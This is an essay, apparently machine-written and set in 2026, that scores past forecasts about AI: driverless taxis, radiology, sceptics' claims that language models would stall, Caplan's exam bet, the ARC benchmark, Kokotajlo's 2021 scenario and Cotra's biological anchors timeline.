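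His clearest miss is the taxi service he didn't expect before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service looks and feels like what he described, eight years early, but he doesn't count it as a full miss because people help the cars remotely. He has some reason for this, since companies in 2018 were promising cars that needed no human help, and much of the expected profit came from not paying drivers. He says people believe the cars get help every few miles, though the companies don't publish the rate.

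Still, Brooks's forecast was about a driverless taxi that could take passengers where they wanted to go, and it didn't mention remote staff. A passenger in San Francisco can now order such a taxi. Brooks also complains that Waymo often won't stop right at his house, which is a real but small limitation. Most judges would mark the forecast as wrong.

Brooks has since agreed, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* from mid-2026, to count services with remote helpers towards his forecast about 50 cities, which makes it easier to prove him wrong. He thought the forecast was safe because Waymo planned to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then need five times as many in 2027. Waymo has instead nearly tripled its cities, so it would need between three and four times as many in 2027. That is still unlikely, particularly while it can't use freeways to reach airports, but Brooks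 was a little hasty to declare victory with eighteen months left.

Brooks was too optimistic about several other things. He expected some city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and he now says this forecast is "in grave danger". At a time when people were calling him a pessimist about electric cars, he also thought they might reach 30% of US sales as early as 2027. He says his forecasts were a little too optimistic overall.

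### Were the forecasts early or false?

When an interviewer asked Hinton whether he had simply been early about radiologists, he answered, "Yes, but I was way early." Defenders of the driverless-car promises can also say those promises were early, since cars now drive around San Francisco with nobody inside.

Taken literally, the reply fails, because each of these forecasts included a date and missed it. But a forecast that comes true a year late is clearly better than one that never does. It is fairer to judge each forecast by how long the delay was compared with the wait originally forecast, and by whether the same people delivered what they had described.

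Waymo's delay was shorter. In March 2018 the company promised a public driverless service within about nine months, and it launched one after 31. That service covered only some suburbs at first, but Waymo kept working on it and eventually offered what it had promised.

The reply that the forecasts were merely early works badly for the others. Ford and General Motors closed their projects, so an investor who bought their shares for the driverless taxis would have lost the bet even though another company succeeded. More than seven years after Musk promised a million robotaxis, Tesla's fleet is several hundred times smaller than that. Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years, and after ten years people still drive nearly all of them. "Early" reasonably describes the idea that driverless taxis would come, but Zimmer forecast how quickly they would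 replace drivers.

Even Hinton's upper limit of ten years has passed, and radiologists still read scans. He may yet be right that AI will do nearly all the reading, since it keeps improving and can learn from far more images than any person could see. But he now expects radiologists to continue with the rest of their work, which differs from the forecast that led him to say hospitals should stop training them.

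His advice depended on the date because an American who enters medical school needs about nine or ten years to become a fully trained radiologist. Anyone who started in 2016 is only now beginning to practise, at a time of high pay and growing demand. One doctor who wrote about the forecast in The New Republic was in the third year of college when Hinton predicted that the job would become obsolete, and was in the second year of a radiology residency by October 2024.

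## 2018 to 2024: predictions that language models would soon stall

Several well-known scientists expected too little of language models in the same years that Hinton and the car executives expected too much of AI. They often supported their predictions with questions they thought no such model could answer, which anyone can now try on newer models.

The sceptics disagreed with the developers about whether a program that learns only to predict text can pick up knowledge of the world and an ability to reason, and about whether bigger models would keep getting better. Someone could doubt that GPT-2 understood anything and still expect a model a thousand times bigger to be very useful, but most sceptics were pessimistic on both questions.

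Sutskever told the New Yorker in 2019 that if a machine could predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus replied in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay for The Gradient, that "prediction does not equal understanding". He pointed out that Shakespeare's audience could not have predicted that the poet would compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood the comparison perfectly well.

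### What a scaling law leaves out

Branwen (2020) made the fullest case for the developers' side in *The scaling hypothesis*. He described what a model has to learn as its predictions improve, measuring its error in bits per character (one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss). A program that guesses at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces that to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. People have an error of about 0.7 bits, and the remaining gap consists of rare, difficult cases. For example, a model might predict that ice cream in a freezer will melt, and it has to learn something about freezers to correct that error.

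Branwen admitted that this argument had always felt to him "too much like a magic trick". It might be true in theory but require more text than exists, or an absurdly large computer. Scaling laws made it look practical. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's error falls as a power of the computation used to train it:

L = a × C^(−b)

For GPT-3 and its smaller versions, the error L fell with computation C according to L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, with C in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, which gives an error of 1.73. Ten times as much computation cuts the error by only about 10%, and halving the error takes nearly two million times as much. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 64 times as much computation as GPT-3. If the same formula held, its error was about 18% lower.

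Nobody can tell from an 18% lower average error whether a model will pass an economics exam. Branwen gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Any reader would notice the mistake, but a model that always got such pronouns right would have an average error less than 0.02 bits per character below that of a model that guessed. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* likewise warns that scaling laws don't directly predict benchmark scores, because the benchmarks test something other than predicting text. Branwen's answer to what a bigger model would learn was "I don't know", and he didn't know of anyone who did.

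Optimists sometimes forgot that nobody knew how much computation a given ability would require. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a graph that placed GPT-2 level with a preschooler and an automated AI researcher some way above GPT-4. Vox's *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong* objected that the scale was "completely invented". An automated AI researcher might have required five, six or ten more tenfold increases in computation.

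### Marcus's trick questions

Marcus tested GPT-2 in January 2020 by typing the beginning of a story and letting the model continue. When a story put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. Marcus called the model a "clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches".

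In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. That August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a new set of failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). One prompt described a thirsty person with a cold who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Another prompt described a lawyer with stained trousers, and in GPT-3's continuation he went to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that more data makes a model more fluent but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

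They had designed the prompts to be difficult, and had dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 handled sensibly. Their list therefore shows that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not how often it failed. Testing a later model on such a list also exaggerates its improvement. Suppose a model gets 60% of such prompts right, more or less at random, and a critic publishes only the failures. If he runs the same model on those failures again, it will get about 60% of them right without having improved.

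Later models improved much more than that. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described a pattern in *My Bet* in 2022. A critic shows that a new model fails at a trivial task and argues that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and critics find a slightly less trivial one. Vox's columnist had noticed the same pattern, and had once heard experts say that deep learning could never program.

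In a reply that Alexander quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right, but saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem had gone away. Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*. He doubted that each new model would avoid the last one's blunders, and argued, correctly, that even if it did, this would not show that it was approaching general intelligence. He also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, and attributed this to the program's lack of intentions, but within about a year people were using ChatGPT for both.

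Some people also suspected that OpenAI had simply corrected the embarrassing answers. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a retest of questions about meaningless correlations involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had earlier made up various explanations, but on the retest it always answered that there was no known reason. Staff might have written that answer, but general training to follow instructions could have had the same effect, and retesting old questions can't show which caused the change.

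In Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus explained his thesis about how neural networks generalise with one of his own experiments from the 1990s. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. It could copy some even numbers it had never seen, but it failed on odd numbers. An even binary number always ends in 0, so the network had never needed to end its output with a 1. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus thinks language models have the same weakness on a vast scale, and that this is why they go wrong when someone changes the details of a familiar river-crossing puzzle.

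A single answer about cranberry juice, right or wrong, is very little evidence for or against this thesis. Testing it requires a large number of new problems that don't resemble the training data.

### The wall of 2022

In March 2022, Marcus made a broader claim in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and were perhaps approaching "a point of diminishing returns". He argued that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, much as Moore's law about computer chips had arguably begun to slow. Models bigger than GPT-3 had shown little improvement on some measures of toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also cited a late 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, in which a program with hand-written rules beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

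Less than a month after Marcus suggested that language models faced a limit on reasoning and common sense, Google announced PaLM, a model three times the size of GPT-3 and much better at reasoning problems. GPT-4 followed within about a year.

His prediction about truthfulness was more accurate. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on a test based on popular misconceptions after pretraining alone. It improved much more after OpenAI trained it on people's judgements of its answers.

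Marcus's forecast is impossible to score because he hedged it with "may" and "perhaps". He had made a similar one in *Deep Learning*, a 2018 critique, where he wrote that the field "may well be approaching a wall" and that he had anticipated this in 2012. Someone who repeats a warning for ten years will probably be right eventually, but a reader in 2022 could not have told from Marcus's warnings when to expect the wall.

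Marcus later told Hoffmann that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". Much of it was, and GPT-4 does not refute that claim. But the essay also suggested that scaling was already reaching its limits, and its title was in the present tense. When reports of a slowdown appeared in late 2024, Marcus took them as support for the essay.

### LeCun's table

In *Yann LeCun*, a January 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun pointed out that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text was "never going to learn about this".

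GPT-4 could answer the question easily little more than a year later. LeCun's remark was on the internet by then, so the model could have learned the answer from it, but it also gave sensible answers when people changed the objects. He was probably wrong about what text contains. Few people write that things move with the table they are on, but plenty have written about bumping a table and spilling a drink, or wheeling in a trolley of plates, and a model can infer the general fact from such passages.

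LeCun argued that most knowledge comes from observing and acting in the physical world. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. The text used to train a language model came to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, a fiftieth as much, although a person would need 170,000 years to read it. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of what the eye receives repeats what it received a moment earlier, and children born blind also learn how tables behave. But knowing that a glass moves with a tray is different from being able to carry the tray, and the slow progress of laundry-folding robots fits LeCun's view quite well.

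In talks from 2023 he added a mathematical argument. Suppose each word fragment has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of n fragments is right is then:

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each fragment of an answer has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, an answer of 1,000 fragments has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 fragments has a chance of about one in 22,000. The calculation is correct, but models can recover from errors. DeepSeek's reasoning model learned to check its own steps, and such models now solve hard problems with answers many thousands of fragments long.

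In September 2026, LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's "For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence". Like Sutton, who made a similar claim, he gave no date by which it could be tested.

### Hofstadter's towels

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind. "The Shallowness of Google Translate", his January 2018 article in The Atlantic, describes how he asked Google Translate to put a passage into French about a couple who own two of everything, such as his and her cars and his and her towels. French possessives agree in gender with the thing owned, not the owner. Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which could mean "his car and his car", and lost the point of the passage.

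Hofstadter accepted that machines might one day translate jokes, novels and poems, but only when they were "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are", which he believed was "still extremely far away".

Today's language models can distinguish his towels from hers in French by adding the words for "of him" and "of her", and they translate ordinary prose very well. Hofstadter's forecast about translation has therefore largely failed. The example doesn't show whether the models have acquired something like ideas and experiences or whether good translation needs less of them than he supposed, so his view of what understanding requires remains open.

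In June 2022 Douglas Hofstadter was still unimpressed by language models. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it gave them a date. A year later, after the release of GPT-4, he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim how traumatic it was when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He now thought that AI might soon far surpass people. But he still complained in The Atlantic that summer that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name was nothing like his own writing.

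### Caplan's examinations

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labor economics course, and it earned a D. In January 2023, Caplan announced in *AI Bet!* that he had bet $500 with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI. By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice will take Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each. Barnett wins if it gets an A on at least five. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist. Caplan's main reason for betting was his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised.

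Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100, above the 60 needed for an A. Only three of Caplan's students had done better. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029.

Those expectations imply a rough probability. If each of six exams had an independent 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five A's would be 7 in 64, or 11%. After GPT-4's result Caplan put his own chance of winning at 10% to 15%, so he went from thinking he would very probably win to thinking he would very probably lose. (The exams aren't really independent, since one AI takes them all, so his original chance of losing should have been higher than 11%.)

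Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the suggested answers on his blog. In April he gave it a new exam, and it got the top score (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, 2023). A new exam is much better evidence than any retest of an old question. Barnett had also graded the first exam himself, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, and thought it deserved an A, though "not by a huge margin".

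The bet remains open until 2029, and Caplan declined to concede early. By about the start of 2025, a prediction market listed on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put his chance of winning at 7%.

Caplan's wider claim was that AI would disappoint, and GPT-4's A in labor economics doesn't settle that. As one of his readers commented, exam results have little to do with the skills a job requires. GPT-4 also made a basic mistake on the exam, answering that licensing car mechanics would not raise their wages if the quality of their work stayed the same. Wages would rise because the supply of mechanics would fall, and Caplan gave the answer 3 out of 10. But he says that base rates "clearly failed" him. Another reader had warned him that someone who always bets against new technologies will be right 95% of the time and miss all the ones that matter.

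### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced ARC-AGI, a benchmark that could help test Marcus's thesis. It consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid changing into another, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help much.

In June 2024 François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop offered more than a million dollars in prizes for progress on Chollet's ARC benchmark. They wrote on their website, "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel the same month that language models were an "off-ramp" on the way to general intelligence. GPT-3 had scored 0% on the benchmark in 2020, and GPT-4o was scoring about 5%.

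That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet reported the result on the prize's website and called it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

The claim that progress had stalled therefore held for six months. Chollet's narrower thesis was that pretraining gives a model a huge store of patterns but little ability to combine them in new ways to solve unfamiliar problems. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to reason at length before answering, and Chollet argued that no amount of extra computation would have got GPT-4 to the same score. He was probably right, since four years of bigger models had raised scores by five points. But o3 reasoned in text and learned to do so on top of ordinary pretraining, so OpenAI had made substantial progress with language models even if they were an off-ramp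 from the path to general intelligence.

By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original benchmark, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5". That March the foundation had released a third version, made of small interactive games that people can solve without instructions. The best model at the time scored about 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% on one that uses memory tools designed by OpenAI, according to the foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3". The software around a model can therefore greatly affect its score.

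The foundation does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent. Writing about o3, Chollet said we will know general intelligence has arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Such tasks have clearly become harder to invent. OpenAI's language models took four years to go from 0% to about 5% on the first version of the benchmark, while the best score on the third rose from under 1% to above 60% in six months.

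### Where the sceptics were right

Marcus and Davis quoted a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, who compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know. The comparison has held up well. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and judges have since found hundreds of similar filings. Pretraining rewards a model for producing likely text, and a made-up case can look as likely as a real one. Later training has made invention less common but has not eliminated it.

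Reliability still lags behind ability on long tasks. According to Help Net Security's "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI", OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", but people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The tasks have grown from finishing a sentence to doing a day's research, but a critic who wrote in 2020 that you couldn't leave such a system unattended would still be partly right.

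The sceptics were also right that pretraining would not be enough by itself. Developers added training on human feedback, then reinforcement learning, then tools such as calculators and the ability to run code. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, had recommended a "hybrid, knowledge-driven, reasoning-based approach", in which a system would have explicit models of the world and manipulate symbols by rule. A language model that writes a program and runs it is a hybrid of a sort. Marcus deserves only partial credit for this, because he presented his approach as an alternative to ever more data and computation. Developers added tools to models that had plenty of both, and they did not have to write down everyday knowledge by hand.

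### Two better forecasts

Much better forecasts were available in 2020 and 2021. Branwen published *The scaling hypothesis* on the day OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, which he later wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* met with "much scoffing". He argued that the curves showed no sign of bending and that models with trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful. He also expected large pretrained models to become components of other systems, including reinforcement learning systems, and to supply the understanding of the world that those systems lacked. This is close to what happened after 2024.

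Branwen was badly wrong about other companies. *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'", and describes DeepMind and Google Brain as lacking the vision to compete. DeepMind announced a model larger than GPT-3 in December 2021, and after ChatGPT every large technology company joined the race. Branwen also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's error, but he had put GPT-2's error in bits and GPT-3's in nats, a larger unit. In the same unit, the error fell by about 25%. He gave few dates. He has edited the essay since 2020, so it isn't always easy to tell which sentences count as forecasts.

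Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, made a riskier forecast in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote an imaginary history of 2022, assumed it was true when writing 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from this history quickly.

| Year in the scenario | What Kokotajlo described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots that are fun but erratic, and that people pay for | ChatGPT launched in November 2022, with a paid version in early 2023 |
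| 2023 | "Insane" hype, and bitter articles about whether models understand | Both |
| 2024 | Chatbots have found most of their users, and growth slows | ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled in the year to December 2024 |
| 2024 | A chip battle between the US and China, with export controls | The main US controls came in October 2022 |
| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero played at a high level in November 2022 |
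| 2025 | Developers care less about bigger models and more about letting them run longer before answering | OpenAI's o1 did this in September 2024 |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work, and share prices soar | Broadly right |
| 2026 | The internet splits into territories, each with its own AI censorship and propaganda | Nothing on this scale |

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right", before listing exceptions such as the chip controls and Diplomacy. Alexander was introducing a new scenario that the two had worked on together, so he had a reason to be generous. We also hear about Kokotajlo's earlier scenario because it turned out well, and few people reread the ones that didn't. Still, it contains far more checkable detail than anything the sceptics wrote, and a lucky guess would not get so many details right in roughly the right order.

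Kokotajlo's errors about technology were mostly underestimates. He predicted that AI systems in 2025 would produce research ideas that were mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage", and did not foresee that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer. He overestimated AI's effect on society, expecting AI propaganda to have seriously damaged public debate by 2026. He also wrongly predicted, in passing, that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election.

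## 2020: a date for transformative AI calculated from computing power

The scaling curves that impressed Branwen could not show how much computation human-level AI would need. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate that amount from biology and work out when someone could afford it. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

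Cotra forecast when transformative AI (TAI), software that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. She took this to mean that the world economy would grow by 20% to 30% a year, up from 2% to 3%, if people used the software wherever it was profitable. TAI differs from HLMI, which the surveys defined by what machines can do.

### How much computation would it take?

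Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP. Cotra considered six hypotheses, based on comparisons with biology, about how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.

The lifetime hypothesis compares training a system with raising a person. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a person has lived 10⁹ seconds by age 32, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because neural networks need far more practice than people (GPT-3 trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading). She also gave less weight to amounts below 10²⁷ FLOP, because some rich company would probably have built such a system already if so little were enough. The middle of her range was then about 10²⁸ FLOP.

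The evolution hypothesis is based on the total computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons appeared, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that our average ancestor was something like a tiny worm. A population of 10²¹ worms, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP. By this estimate, training AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution.

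Three more hypotheses suppose a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra estimated its training with this formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation for each second of the system's experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is its number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of attempts it must learn from. With α at about 0.8, ten times as many parameters require about six times as many attempts. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to judge how well an attempt went. A prediction of the next word can be checked almost at once, but a plan for a research project may take years to judge.

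Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used short (seconds or minutes), medium (hours or days) and long (months or years) horizons. The short horizon gave about 10³¹ FLOP, or 32 million years of experience at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The long horizon gave 10³⁸ FLOP. The remaining hypothesis, the genome, also needs long horizons, but it requires less computation because it bases the number of parameters on the amount of information in human DNA.

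She then weighted each hypothesis and reserved 10% for the possibility that even evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough. In that case, she assumed there would be no transformative AI this century.

### When could anyone afford it?

The other half of the model covers the supply of computation. Cotra assumed in 2020 that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double about every two years until it equaled 1% of the largest economy's GDP. For the medium horizon, she assumed that better methods would halve the required computation every two years.

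The three trends together determine the growth of effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the savings from better methods. Halving the price of computation every 2.5 years multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.32 a year. Doubling the budget every 2.5 years, a slightly cautious figure, gives another factor of 1.32, and halving the computation required every two years gives 1.41. Multiplied together, these make effective computation grow about 2.5-fold a year.

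If a system needs N FLOP and effective computation starts at 10²³ in 2020 and grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is:

t = log₁₀(N / 10²³) / log₁₀(g)

The middle of Cotra's combined estimate was about 10³⁵, which leaves a gap of twelve powers of ten. With g = 2.5, the wait is 12 / 0.40, or 30 years, and the date is 2050. Doubling g to 5 shortens the wait to 12 / 0.70, or 17 years, and moves the date to 2037.

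The table applies the formula to each hypothesis. The last column uses 10.7, the yearly growth that Epoch AI's data later implied.

| Hypothesis | Weight | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Date at 2.5× a year | Date at 5× | Date at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2033 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 2040 | 2031 | 2028 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 2046 | 2035 | 2030 |
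| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2036 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2058 | 2041 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2065 | 2046 | 2037 |

In her own calculation, Cotra spread each hypothesis over many powers of ten and assumed growth faster than 2.5 before 2025 and slower once budgets reached their limit. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's best guesses gave an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Scott Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the model reached 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050.

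### The input that was furthest off

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander returned to the forecast and asked why such a good model had produced a date he now found implausibly late. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card on a different model, Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's. Davidson had allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025, and Alexander argues that most of Crox's criticisms also apply to Cotra's model.

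According to Epoch AI, the computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and better methods made it 3.0 times as effective each year, for a combined growth of 10.7-fold a year (the factors are rounded). Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. Both left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Their serious error was to assume that methods would improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by 200%.

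Those percentages understate the difference because the gains compound. Over ten years, a factor of 1.3 a year makes computation 14 times as effective, while a factor of 3.0 makes it 59,000 times as effective. Correcting Cotra's model also multiplies the yearly growth of effective computation by 3.0 / 1.3, or 2.3, which is slightly more than the doubling in the example above.

Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 researchers could do it with 1/44 of the original amount. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

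She then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a well-defined test such as image classification but not at transformative AI, so progress towards it should be slower. The argument was reasonable, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. Alexander's explanation is that researchers had already found most of the savings on AlexNet's easy task, while plenty remained to be found at the frontier. Her adjustment accounted for about 30% of her shortfall, measured in powers of ten, and the rest came from the paper's own figure.

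Methods were probably already improving at the faster rate when Cotra wrote her report, but nobody had measured it for language models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which found that methods improved about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, and most of those years came before Cotra's report.

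### How good are the new measurements?

Several estimates agree with Epoch AI's. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a halving of the necessary computation every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year; a guess of 4 a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and a figure of 3 a year by Gundlach and colleagues, who studied the price of running models. "Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word for this progress, since better training data also counts, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

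The MIRI post itself gives a much higher figure, 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025. It looked at how little computation later developers could use to match a capability that someone else had already reached. A critic in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Any later model looks very efficient compared with those two. Three a year seems a fair central figure, but it could easily be off by a third.

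The simple formula also leaves out Cotra's ceiling on the total savings from better methods, which for the medium horizon was a thousandfold by 2100. At her rate, the savings would take 20 years to reach the ceiling. At a factor of 3.0 a year, they would take a little over six and reach it in 2026. Correcting her rate but keeping her ceiling therefore moves the date by much less than 13 years. The date moves by the full 13 years only if the ceiling was also too low. For the ceiling to be right, methods would have to stop improving about now. That seems unlikely, although the measurements come from tasks that models can already do, and Cotra's ceiling was for one that they can't.

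### Hardware and spending

Cotra had the trend in hardware prices about right but started from too high a price. In 2020 she estimated that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025. In 2022 she raised that to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, nearly ten times as much. She had based the original estimate on the rental price of an older chip, while a newer one was two to three times as powerful and big companies paid a third to a half as much. Developers had also learned to use more of their chips' capacity. According to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already higher than Cotra's revised figure for 2025.

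If effective computation grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes two and a half years to grow tenfold, so a tenfold error in either its level or the amount a system needs moves the forecast date by that much. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds for decades.

The critics who thought Cotra was too bold forecast spending less accurately than she did. Hadshar compared her inputs with those of the superforecasters, the generalists in the 2022 forecasting tournament. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. Developers had already passed $35 million by 2023. Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025, which was more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate for 2023. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date for transformative AI of about 2090.

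They were closer than Cotra on methods, with a halving every 1.6 years, but their question was about image classification and so left out the adjustment she had made. Even 1.6 years is more than twice the eight months Epoch AI has since measured for language models.

### Where the forecast stands

It is too early in 2026 to test Cotra's median date of 2050 for transformative AI. She gave it only about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, so its absence so far is what she expected, and its arrival in 2032 would have been only somewhat surprising under her forecast. Some of her inputs have turned out to be wrong, which makes her date less credible.

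Alexander goes further and says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He supports this partly by citing the dates people now discuss, from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but those are also forecasts and could all be wrong. His evidence about methods is much stronger, but it only shows that effective computation is growing faster than Cotra thought. Economic growth of 20% to 30% a year would also require companies to use the system very widely, and the delays to driverless cars and the continued demand for radiologists are reasons to expect that to take a while.

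Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), before most of this evidence existed. She now gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The update appeared in August, three months before ChatGPT. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to events. She also became slightly less confident about the billion-dollar training run, because technology shares had just fallen sharply.

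She seems to have changed her forecast again since then. A 2026 summary, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, gives her date for "AI research parity" as early 2030. That milestone concerns AI research alone and should come well before a transformed world economy, so the difference between the two dates doesn't show how far her forecast has moved.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in an essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He noted that Moravec had compared brains with computers in the 1980s and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. He also thought researchers would probably build general AI by methods nobody had yet found. In the essay's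 imaginary dialogue, a character called OpenPhil laughs at the ideas of 13 years earlier as "quaint and archaic" and is sure that the right methods have now arrived.

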